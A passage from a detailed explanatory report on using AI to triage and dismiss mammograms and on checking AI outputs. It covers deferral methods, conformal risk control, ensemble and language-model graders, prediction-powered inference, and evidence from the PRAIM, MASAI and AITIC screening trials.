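Here a(z) is the share of all cancers that have score z and that clinicians would find, and b(z) is the share of all healthy women who have score z and whom clinicians would wrongly recall. λ sets the relative weight of sensitivity and specificity. CoDoC defers to clinicians where the result is positive. If a(z) is 1% and b(z) is 0.4% for a narrow band of scores, CoDoC defers with λ = 0.5 but lets the AI decide with λ = 0.2.

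When the past cases include few cancers, many pairs of thresholds can perform equally well on them, and the data don't show which pair will work best in future. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, the preprint of the CoDoC study, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) smooth the score distributions so that one unusual case has less influence on the choice of thresholds.

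Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer within 39 months. With double reading as the fallback, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%. That is about a fifth fewer false alarms, somewhat less than the 25% in the preprint's abstract. Sensitivity was slightly higher, and clinicians did 1.4 fewer readings per case. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly.

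Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred training examples. But in breast screening, a few hundred ordinary cases would contain two or three cancers. The British version was trained on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers. Dvijotham and Cemgil also stress that the research was "purely theoretical" and used historic data, so no clinician worked with the system.

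CoDoC's estimates also go out of date if clinicians become more tired, less practised or more used to AI. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) is about adapting deferral to fatigue. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) considers whether the AI's own uncertainty could replace a learned deferral rule. Any service that updates a learned rule will need new clinician opinions from an audit sample.

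### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a score threshold from the miss rate that a service will accept. Suppose a calibration set contains n cancers, k of which score below a proposed threshold. The threshold is acceptable only if (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no higher than the permitted miss rate. Adding 1 to both counts includes the next cancer, on the cautious assumption that the AI will miss it.

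For a limit of 2%, the 30 cancers in the earlier example are too few even if the AI misses none, because 1 ÷ 31 is 3.2%. The method needs at least 49. It guarantees an average miss rate of at most 2% among future cancers, however good or bad the AI is, but a poor AI will dismiss few cases.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the service might have drawn, so it gives less assurance about the threshold the service actually uses. With 49 cancers and none below the threshold, there is still a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2%. A service that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold misses no more than 2% of cancers needs an exact limit, which requires about 150 cancers with none missed.

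Future cases must also resemble the calibration cases, an assumption called exchangeability. A new scanner could violate it immediately. Even when it holds, the average miss rate can be low while the AI works badly for one group of patients. If the AI misses 11% of cancers in a group that accounts for a tenth of all cancers, and 1% of the rest, it misses 2% overall.

### What TRUST's certificate covers

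TRUST takes dismissal into account during training. Before each pass through the images, the software resets a provisional dismissal threshold using cases set aside for this purpose. During the pass, it penalises the model for every cancer image that scores below the threshold or less than 0.10 above it, which trains the model to score cancers well above the dismissal range.

Shafie and colleagues tested the system on the Canadian dataset, which contains 149 cancers, and on a competition dataset from the United States and Australia. They also trained it on the competition dataset and tested it on the Canadian one. The table shows the results when the target was to keep 98% of cancers for a radiologist to review. The paper gives the limits and dismissal rates, which imply the numbers of cancers dismissed.

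| Test | Cancers among cases tested | Cases dismissed | Cancers dismissed | 99% upper limit per 1,000 dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 119 of 4,797 | 947 (19.7%) | 1 | 7.0 |
| Competition | 389 of 9,530 | 1,364 (14.3%) | 6 | 10.6 |
| Trained on competition, tested on Canadian | 119 of 4,797 | 621 (13.0%) | 1 | 10.6 |

With the threshold fixed during training, the system dismissed only 15.5% of the Canadian cases and 9.9% of the competition cases. Of the five versions tested, TRUST dismissed the most competition cases but had the lowest area under the ROC curve, which is another reason not to choose a system by that measure. All five areas were about 0.72, well below the 0.89 average that Ciurescu and colleagues found for other systems, so a stronger model might dismiss far more cases.

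The limits apply to groups with unusually high cancer rates. About 25 per 1,000 of the Canadian cases had cancer, and the competition's organisers had added cancer cases to raise the rate in their dataset to 41 per 1,000. If TRUST performed equally well where the rate was 7 per 1,000, the cancer rate among dismissed cases would drop from 1.1 to about 0.3 per 1,000 in the Canadian test and from 4.4 to about 0.7 in the competition test. The Canadian upper limit would fall from 7 to about 2. The certificate's figures are therefore too high for ordinary screening, but the lower figures hold only if the cancers there are equally easy to detect. The competition dataset also counts only cancers found at screening, so its certificate doesn't cover interval cancers.

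Shafie and colleagues used a fifth of the cases to set each threshold and excluded those cases from the certificate. But they reported a result only if the AI also met its target on the remaining cases, and with so few cancers, meeting the target depends heavily on luck.

In the Canadian data, the threshold is just below the lowest-scoring of 30 cancers, and the AI reaches the 98% target if it misses no more than two of the other 119. It falls short if the three lowest-scoring of all 149 cancers are among those 119, which happens in about half of random splits (roughly 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), regardless of which AI is used. The failure of conventional training to reach the target is therefore weak evidence that TRUST is better. The stated 99% confidence also no longer strictly holds, because limits were published only for results that passed.

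The certificates for the first two tests also don't apply to a system that anyone could install, because the scores came from five separately trained models. In the external test, Shafie and colleagues used a single model but chose a new threshold using a fifth of the Canadian data. A hospital doing the same would need its own cases with known outcomes. At a rate of 7 cancers per 1,000 women, it would need data from about 4,300 women to collect 30 cancers.

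### Cases that need a clinician whatever the score

A clinician needs to read the mammogram of a woman who reports a lump, even if it has the lowest possible score, because the AI assesses only the images. A low score is also not enough to skip review when an image is blurred or badly positioned, because the tumour may be hidden or outside the picture. The service should repeat the image if possible and otherwise have a clinician read it.

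Researchers often leave out difficult cases, so their results don't measure accuracy on those cases. Leibig and colleagues included only women without symptoms whose examinations had the four standard views. Their accuracy results also exclude the 12.3% of mammograms that came from less common makes of scanner. All the Canadian images used to test TRUST came from one model of scanner, built between 2008 and 2010.

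A service can't rely on the AI alone to recognise unfamiliar cases. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so radiologists read more of their mammograms. But the AI would have caused the combined system to miss one screen-detected cancer, and it was confident about that case. Verboom told RSNA that neural networks tend to be overconfident. The software should therefore check the patient's record for reasons a case needs review, such as symptoms, missing views or an untested scanner, before it considers the AI's score.

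If a service excludes 10% of women and the AI dismisses half the rest, 45% of mammograms go unread instead of 50%. The service should apply the exclusions before it chooses the threshold and counts the cancers, so that it tests the AI on the same kinds of cases the AI will later dismiss. Women with symptoms will always need a clinician. The exclusion for a new scanner or a group with little data can end once the service has enough of those cases to test the threshold on them.

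## Checking AI outputs automatically

A simple program can look up a patient's symptoms or the make of scanner without a clinician. Software can also examine the images before the AI reads them and the AI's output afterwards.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check | Image files and their headers | Accept, repeat the image, or send to a clinician | A tumour that the AI misses on a good image |
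| Consistency check | The AI's report and the patient's record | A list of contradictions | A false statement that contradicts nothing in the record |
| Second model or ensemble | The same images | The level of agreement with the AI | Errors that the models share |
| Language model as grader | A draft report or extracted data, preferably with the correct answer | A score or a list of errors | Errors the grader doesn't recognise, and mistakes in the "correct" answer |

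### Image quality and missing views

A standard mammogram has four images, two of each breast, and the header of each file normally gives the side and the view. A program can check that all four are there, that none is blank or a duplicate, and that the name and date match the appointment. But if someone swaps the left and right labels, all four views still appear to be present. Judging whether an image is blurred or cuts off part of the breast is harder and usually takes another AI model, which makes errors of its own.

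A service can't assume that its diagnostic AI will reject an unusable image. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, tested four small, openly available models that answer questions about images. They replaced the mammograms with an unrelated photograph, a blank image or no image at all, and offered "none of the above" as an answer. When asked to grade suspicion on the BI-RADS scale, InternVL3 chose that answer 91% of the time, but MedGemma never did, and graded photographs and blank images as if they were mammograms. These models aren't licensed for screening, and the software in GEMINI did reject examinations outside its intended use, but a separate program that rejects unusable images is still a sensible precaution.

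The data attached to images need checking too. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* scored collections of cancer images on validity, meaning whether values were plausible and in the expected format. Scores ranged from 62% to 75%, with past breast cancer cases scoring highest. Data collectors had corrected their entries for those cases after a first round of scoring, so the check seems to have helped.

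### Contradictions between report and record

A consistency check compares the AI's report with the service's existing records. It might flag a report that places a tumour in the left breast when the biopsy came from the right, or one that dates the start of chemotherapy before the diagnosis. *A Scalable Quality Assurance Process for Curating Oncology Electronic Health Records* (Lavery, Lepisto and colleagues, 2022) describes using programmed queries to check cancer records from four institutions. People also extracted some of the data twice.

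Someone has to think of each rule in advance, and language models can now help. In *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025), a model wrote plausibility tests based on published sources. The tests found 20 to 43 discrepancies per patient group in records that had already passed standard checks. A discrepancy doesn't show which entry is wrong, so a person may still have to find out.

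*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) describes a more thorough check of text. A language model compared prose descriptions of 1,190 patients with their coded records and corrected the prose. It then extracted the values from the prose and converted them back into codes, which matched the originals with an average score of 94.6%. A mismatch can reveal an omission or a wrong value. But if a model misreads a code the same way in both directions, the codes will match even though the text is wrong.

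### Agreement with other models

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, a Stanford system for checking commercial AI products whose inner workings are secret. The team tested it on an AI system that looks for bleeding inside the skull, using 2,919 head CT scans. Five other models with different designs assessed the same scans, and the team used the number that agreed with the AI as a measure of confidence in its result.

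| AI result | All five models agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly found a bleed | 632 | 151 |
| Correctly found no bleed | 847 | 697 |
| False alarm | 21 | 39 |
| Missed a bleed | 117 | 415 |

The AI made 592 errors, and at least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of them. All five agreed with it on the other 138 (23%). In most of these cases, the scan showed either very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it.

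The AI missed 40% of the 1,315 bleeds, and all five models agreed with it on 117 of those misses. If each model had also missed 40% of the bleeds, but independently of the AI and of each other, all five would have agreed with only about 1% of the AI's misses, or five or six scans.

Full agreement among the five models is still informative. If 5% of patients have a bleed, these results imply that about 22 in every 1,000 normal results from the AI would be wrong, compared with about 9 in every 1,000 where all five models agreed.

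Similar training data may explain some of the shared errors. Fang and colleagues trained the five models on a public collection of scans and don't know whether the company that made the AI used it too. They also tested an open-source AI system, training it on half of that collection and the five models on the other half. The halves shared no scans, but any bias in how people had labelled the collection would have affected both. Fang and colleagues suggest that language models could extract labels for future training from radiology reports. That would save work, but if the radiologist had missed a bleed, the label would be wrong and the ensemble might learn to miss similar ones.

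The benefit also depends on how the service handles disagreement. Fang and colleagues sent a normal result for closer review only if all five models disagreed with it. At 5% prevalence, their figures imply that this would correct about four of the 22 wrong results per 1,000 and cause about 14 unnecessary reviews. They conclude that the benefit doesn't outweigh the false alarms, but three or four unnecessary reviews for each missed bleed found seems worthwhile. The calculation assumes that radiologists are always right when they review a scan.

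### Agreement within one model

Some models give an answer, a confidence score and an explanation, and software can check whether the three are consistent. Nam and colleagues asked their four models for all three on thousands of mammograms. On the BI-RADS task, the answer was wrong but the explanation supported the right category in fewer than 5% of cases. Depending on the model, both were wrong in 56% to 92% of cases and both were right in 3% to 34%.

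Nam and colleagues count cases where the answer and explanation were both wrong as agreement, although the two could point to different wrong categories. Even so, checking for conflicts between answer and explanation would have missed many of the errors. Sending low-confidence answers to a clinician would not have helped much either, because the models typically gave their chosen answers confidence scores of 90 to 100 out of 100.

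Asking the question again in a different form revealed more. When Nam and colleagues shuffled the answer options and added irrelevant ones, the models changed 40% to 99% of their answers, which suggests that many of the original answers had little to do with the image. A service could run this test on every case without a clinician, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

These results come from weak models. On one dataset, the best of the four graded 42% of the mammograms correctly, while always choosing the most common category would have been correct for 59%. Purpose-built screening AI may be much more consistent, but that would not be evidence of accuracy either.

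### Measuring errors in text

An AI system that drafts a report or extracts a cancer's stage can enter a wrong value, omit a finding or invent one. Studies often combine these errors in a single number called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct findings ÷ (2 × correct findings + invented findings + omitted findings)

A service should count omitted and invented findings separately, even though omissions take longer to find, because two systems with the same F1 score can cause different harms. For example, if a set of reports should contain 300 findings, a system that omits 30 and invents none has an F1 score of 95%, as does one that omits none and invents 33. The first might leave cancers untreated, and the second might send healthy people for biopsies.

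Accuracy per field can also look better than accuracy per patient. If a system extracts 15 fields per patient, gets each one right 98% of the time, and makes errors independently, 26% of patients will have at least one wrong field. If the errors cluster in a few difficult records, fewer patients will be affected, but each of those records will contain more errors.

The harm an error can cause depends on which data field is wrong. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* compares tools that extract details such as tumour stage. During development on 150 cases, refining one tool's instructions raised accuracy from 85% to 92% for T stage (the extent of the original tumour) and from 96% to 99% for M stage (whether the cancer has spread to distant organs). M-stage errors were rarer, but an M-stage error could change the aim of treatment from cure to relief of symptoms.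 Reviewers can record what each error would have led to if missed, and the service can report the serious ones separately.

Small samples can easily miss rare but serious errors. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), three doctors checked data that language models had extracted from hospital discharge summaries, marking each item right or wrong. The researchers calculated that they needed 171 cases for each section of the summary to estimate accuracy to within 6 percentage points. Accuracy was between 92.2% and 99.8%. That is precise enough to compare sections, but a dangerous type of error that never appeared in 171 cases could still affect up to 1.7% of cases, by the same calculation as for missed cancers.

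### Language models as graders

Because checking text takes so long, researchers increasingly give the job to another language model. Grading is easiest when the grader has the correct answer and only has to decide whether the output matches it. Without that answer, the grader has to work it out from the notes or images, and is more likely to repeat the first model's mistake.

*VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system that collects information for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. The system extracted 15 details for each of 1,180 patients with chest cancers, and the language model GPT-5 graded all 17,700 entries against reference answers. GPT-5 marked 99.1% of the radiotherapy entries and 94.8% of the allergy entries as correct. It also helped to produce the entries, so it may have marked some of its own misreadings as correct, although the reference answers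 should have limited this.

Clinicians checked GPT-5's grading for 30 randomly chosen patients. Even if they had agreed with every detail, the grading could still have contained at least one error for nearly 10% of patients.

The choice of grader can change the results. Nam and colleagues used a rule-based program to decide which category each explanation supported. The program agreed with a human annotator on 81% of 120 explanations, and a language model did about as well. But the program and the language model agreed with each other on only 71% of roughly 8,000 other explanations. The South African study *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) is useful for examining this problem because either a human panel or a group of language models can score the same diagnoses.

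A grader that is usually right can still give a misleading error rate. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 2% of outputs are wrong, it will flag 6.7% of them all, and most of the flagged outputs will be correct. If the true error rate then halves to 1%, the share flagged will fall only to 5.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to correct for these mistakes. One is to measure how often the grader errs on a sample that people have also graded, and then solve for the true rate. The paper proves that another method, prediction-powered inference, gives a more precise estimate in large samples.

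### Flatiron's VALID framework

Flatiron Health, an American company, compiles cancer research data from medical records. In *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (2025), Estevez, Singh and colleagues at the company describe VALID, a three-part framework for checking data that language models extract. The first part compares each extracted field with the work of trained people, called abstractors. The second checks for contradictions and implausible values across the dataset. The third tests whether an analysis of the extracted data gives the same result as one based on abstractors' data or an outside source. Estevez and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy by demographic group.

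The third part is needed because small errors can add up. Cohen (2025) explains in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that a date wrong by a few days can put events in the wrong order. Accuracy can also be high overall but low for patients who took a particular drug, often the group researchers want to study.

In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, Ward, Qian and colleagues applied VALID to Flatiron's data on 373,524 patients. For the first part, two abstractors independently extracted each field for 349 to 500 patients, which showed how often people disagree.

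| Part of VALID | Result |
|---|---|
| Fields | F1 score 2.1% lower than abstractors' for first diagnosis and for spread of the cancer, and 0.5% lower for response to hormone treatment |
| Verification | Share of patients with more than one line of treatment for hormone-sensitive cancer that had spread: 3.3% higher than in human-abstracted data |
| Replication, first drug group | Median survival 25.3 months (95% interval 24.9 to 25.8), against 24.4 (23.7 to 25.1) |
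| Replication, second drug group | Median survival 15.8 months (13.9 to 17.2), against 15.9 (14.5 to 17.8) |

The survival results are reassuring for research on groups of patients but weaker evidence for decisions about individuals, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a median. Flatiron supplies the data it tested, so an outside check would be more convincing. Flatiron staff have since extended the framework to British and German records.

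Every part of VALID tests whether the dataset matches the medical record or other datasets, so a pathologist's mistake in the record would pass as correct.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to correct many automated verdicts with a few human ones. Suppose an automated check finds errors in 4.0% of 10,000 AI outputs. The service then picks another 500 outputs at random from the same work, and both clinicians and the automated check assess them. Clinicians find errors in 6.0% of the 500 and the automated check finds errors in 4.4%, so the check is 1.6 percentage points too low on average. Adding the difference to the large set gives the corrected estimate:

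4.0% + (6.0% − 4.4%) = 5.6%

The method doesn't assume that the automated check is accurate. If the check is too lenient or too strict, the difference on the random 500 shows by how much. But the correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 outputs are wrong.

#### When it narrows the interval

The uncertainty has two sources, which add together:

variance = (variance of the automated verdicts ÷ N) + (variance of the clinician–check differences ÷ n)

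Here N is 10,000 and n is 500, so the second term usually dominates. That term depends on whether clinicians and the automated check find the same errors, which can't be determined from the percentages alone. On the 500 outputs, clinicians found 30 errors and the check found 22. The table shows three possible overlaps between these two sets of errors.

| Errors found by both | By clinicians only | By the check only | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
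|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 0 | 5.6% | 4.4% to 6.8% |
| 18 | 12 | 4 | 5.6% | 4.0% to 7.2% |
| 8 | 22 | 14 | 5.6% | 3.2% to 8.0% |

The clinicians' 500 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 6.0%, with an interval of 3.9% to 8.1%. The correction therefore narrows the interval in the first two rows but widens it in the third, where most of the check's alarms are false. When errors are rare, the basic method helps only if clinicians find that more than about half of the alarms are real errors.

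A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the automated verdicts less weight when they are poor. In the third row it would give them a weight of about 0.3 and produce an interval of 3.9% to 7.9%, barely narrower than with clinicians alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method is sure to improve on human labels alone only when the sample is large, although *PPI++* claims that its intervals "always improve" on them. The service has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. For bell-shaped data, the method improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between automated and human scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels but 0.04 with 500. *No Free Lunch* also finds that using the same labels to set the weight and calculate the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in two and using each half to set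 the weight for the other avoids this.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), a large pool of automated verdicts reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the automated and human verdicts. R² is 0.47 in the second row of the table, so the service would need about half as many clinician reviews for the same precision. More automated verdicts would add little, because the benefit levels off at 10 to 20 per human label and the service already has 20.

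A classifier saves a smaller share of labels when the condition being counted is rare. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would reduce the labels needed by 64% if half of the cases were positive. In the collection of skin images that Chen and colleagues use as an example, 1.8% show melanoma, and the same classifier would reduce the labels needed by only 11%.

### What still needs new evidence

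Software can count views, compare dates and search drafts for contradictions in place of clinicians. An automated grader can also do some of the labelling when errors are fairly common and its verdicts tend to agree with those of clinicians, as long as clinicians keep grading a random sample.

Automated verdicts are much less useful for estimating how many cancers the AI has dismissed. At one cancer per 1,000 dismissed cases, a random sample of 500 would contain no cancers about 60% of the time, leaving almost no data for correcting the automated verdicts. Suppose a second AI system flagged half of the cancers among the dismissed cases and 5% of the women without cancer. By the R² rule, using its verdicts would reduce the number of women whose true diagnosis the service had to establish by only 0.4%. The second system would be more useful for choosing which dismissed cases clinicians should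 read, either by sending them the cases it flags or by giving those cases a higher chance of selection for the audit sample.

Prediction-powered inference also corrects the automated check towards the human reviewers' judgements, including their mistakes. A service therefore still needs later tests and diagnoses to count the cancers that no reader could see.

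## Evidence from breast screening

Most studies of reduced reading in breast screening do not yet have data on such later diagnoses. The share of radiologist reading removed, or that would have been removed, was zero in PRAIM (Germany), 44% in MASAI (Sweden), 63.6% in AITIC (Spain) and about 70% in a Norwegian study of tomosynthesis. Of these four, only MASAI has compared interval cancers with and without AI.

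### PRAIM: AI support with two readers

The PRAIM study covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software made by Vara. The software tagged clearly normal mammograms and showed a warning if a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious one, an approach called decision referral. Eisemann and colleagues, who include Vara's chief technology officer, report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

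A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

The result depended heavily on the adjustment because the group without AI ended up with more of the difficult cases. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom and made consensus meetings easier.

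| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

To correct for this, the researchers gave most weight to pairs of radiologists who used both viewers, and balanced the two groups on the AI's tags. These adjustments more than doubled the estimated gain in detection and turned a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall. The researchers also ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so there could still be a moderate bias, which random allocation would have avoided.

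It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. Ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never cause harm, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, but this could be due to chance. Detection of grade 3 cancers, the most aggressive, fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000, but the fall was only just statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. Follow-up could be as short as 200 days, so PRAIM has no interval cancer results yet.

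PRAIM also provides limited evidence that AI makes reading faster, because the researchers could not time readings in the viewer without AI. Mammograms read with AI took an average of 39 seconds if they were tagged normal and 67 seconds if they were not. The review by Sossavi and colleagues mistakenly reports these figures as reading times with and without AI.

#### The mammograms tagged normal

The AI tagged 262,055 mammograms (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists also read these mammograms and found 45 cancers, or 0.17 per 1,000. They recalled another 3,022 women from this group who turned out not to have cancer, or 67 for each cancer found. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of radiologist-detected cancers is about 0.22 per 1,000, well below the 0.5 in the illustrative staged plan.

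However, the tag may have affected what the radiologists found. Among tagged mammograms, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the other group. The gap is just small enough to be due to chance, but radiologists who saw the tag may also have searched less carefully. Some radiologists in the other group would also have seen the tag in the worklist, so even 0.23 may be too low.

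Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if no one had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15.0% lower. Dismissing more than half the mammograms appears to do almost no harm because the calculation still includes the cancers that the warnings helped to find. In the AI group, radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a warning and only 20 among mammograms tagged normal. A service could find both groups of cancers by using the warnings and still having radiologists read every mammogram.

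The radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 warnings they saw. Follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

MASAI is much stronger evidence, because researchers randomly assigned women to the two groups and tracked interval cancers for two years. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined whether a second did. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than under double reading, which implies that roughly seven in eight women had a single reader.

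Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 and 93 cancers, respectively. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the upper limit was within the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin.

The upper limit of 1.18 allows for an 18% increase in interval cancers. At the Swedish rate, that would be about 32 more per 100,000 women screened, while the lower limit would mean about 62 fewer. The result favours AI but passed the test narrowly. By the standard formula for such a ratio, the upper limit would have exceeded 1.20 if the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82.

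The trial's higher sensitivity with AI (80.5% against 73.8% without) is less decisive than the gap suggests. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so could be cancers that would have come to light at a later screen, cancers that would never have caused harm, or a chance difference between the groups. Any of these would raise sensitivity. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

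The types of interval cancer are more encouraging. With AI, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 without it, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but if screening with AI missed dangerous tumours more often, both counts would probably be higher with AI.

MASAI tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The AI's marks probably helped the remaining radiologist find cancers, but removing the second radiologist probably meant some were missed. Two radiologists who both used AI might have found more cancers than either trial group did. The trial therefore doesn't support removing one radiologist without giving the other AI support.

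The results may also depend on how readily Swedish radiologists recall women. In the interim analysis that Sánchez summarises, they recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. English services recall about twice that share. Radiologists who recall women more readily might raise more false alarms in response to the AI's marks.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. She says the barrier to starting is low because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. That may be harder in England, where the NHS study found that most services still use paper to move cases between reading steps.

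### AITIC: low-risk mammograms without a reader

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2026) describes the AITIC trial, which tested whether radiologists could skip low-risk cases altogether. The trial included 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Each examination went through two parallel reading processes, one with two radiologists working without AI and one with AI.

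In the AI arrangement, examinations that Transpara 1.7 scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The usual double reading continued in parallel, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

| | Two radiologists without AI | AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
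| Share of recalls with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

With the AI arrangement, readings fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15.2%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, which summarises the paper, reports that 54 cancers were found only by the AI arrangement and 24 only by the usual one.

#### What dismissal cost

Of the 24 cancers that the AI arrangement missed, 11 were among the 19,917 examinations that the AI dismissed. Radiologists using AI had read the other 13 and not recalled the women. Reading with AI support therefore gained 54 detections and lost 13, a net gain of 41, while dismissal lost another 11. A service whose radiologists already use AI would already have the net gain, so adding dismissal would only reduce the number of cancers detected.

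*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54. The company also notes that 10 of the 11 dismissed cancers (91%) had each been spotted by only one of the two radiologists, which suggests that they were hard to see. On those figures, a single radiologist reading the dismissed cases would have found about six of the 11 on average.

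Eleven cancers in 19,917 examinations is a rate of 0.55 per 1,000, about three times the rate in PRAIM. The one-sided upper limit is 0.91 per 1,000, so Transpara 1.7 would have failed the first stage of the illustrative plan. Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which made up less than half of the examinations. The rate among dismissed cases was about 1.0 per 1,000 for tomosynthesis and 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary mammography. The ratio between these rates is imprecise because there were so few cancers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

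The total number of cancers in the dismissed group is unknown. AITIC is a paired study, so it cannot compare interval cancers between the two arrangements, but follow-up could reveal cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The dismissed women in Córdoba would have about 15 interval cancers in addition to the 11 if such cancers occurred at the rate Larsen and colleagues found in Norway with the same version of Transpara and the same cut-off.

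#### Recalls

Recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's non-inferiority margin of 5%. The whole confidence interval, 9.0% to 20.6%, lies above that margin. Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate had achieved non-inferiority, but the abstract of the trial's paper states that it was "not noninferior".

About 220 more women would be recalled, and the extra cancers account for 30 of them. The Norwegian estimate is an hour of radiologist time per recall, so these recalls would take about 220 hours. The readings saved would have taken about 450 hours at 41 seconds each, so the recalls would use up nearly half of the time saved.

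A programme with arbitration might have fewer false recalls. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, explains that either reader can recall a woman without review by a panel. If the trial followed the same rule, a woman would be recalled even if only one radiologist accepted a false alarm.

According to the earlier study, the programme introduced AI support in March 2021, a year before the trial began. The radiologists who read without AI may therefore have been used to having it. If that made them less careful, as some researchers suspect happened in the Polish colonoscopy study, AITIC would overstate the gain from AI.

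The type of image affected the results too. With ordinary mammography, the AI arrangement found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, neither detection nor recall changed much, though reading fell by 65.5%. Overall, the AI arrangement found 10% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, so overdiagnosis is a concern here as it is in PRAIM.

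### The Norwegian tomosynthesis study

The reduction in reading was largest in the Norwegian study, but Moshina and colleagues only simulated triage on past examinations. Yao and Chae report that the software's area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers combined. Giving the software earlier images made no significant difference, which is surprising because radiologists rely on them heavily.

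The share of cancers lost in the three studies doesn't follow the amount of reading saved.

| Study | Images | Reading saved | Radiologist-detected cancers dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM recalculation | Mammography | 56.7% | 1.6% (45 of 2,881) |
| AITIC | Mammography and tomosynthesis | 63.6% | 5.6% (11 of 198) |
| Moshina and colleagues | Tomosynthesis | About 70% | 2.7% |

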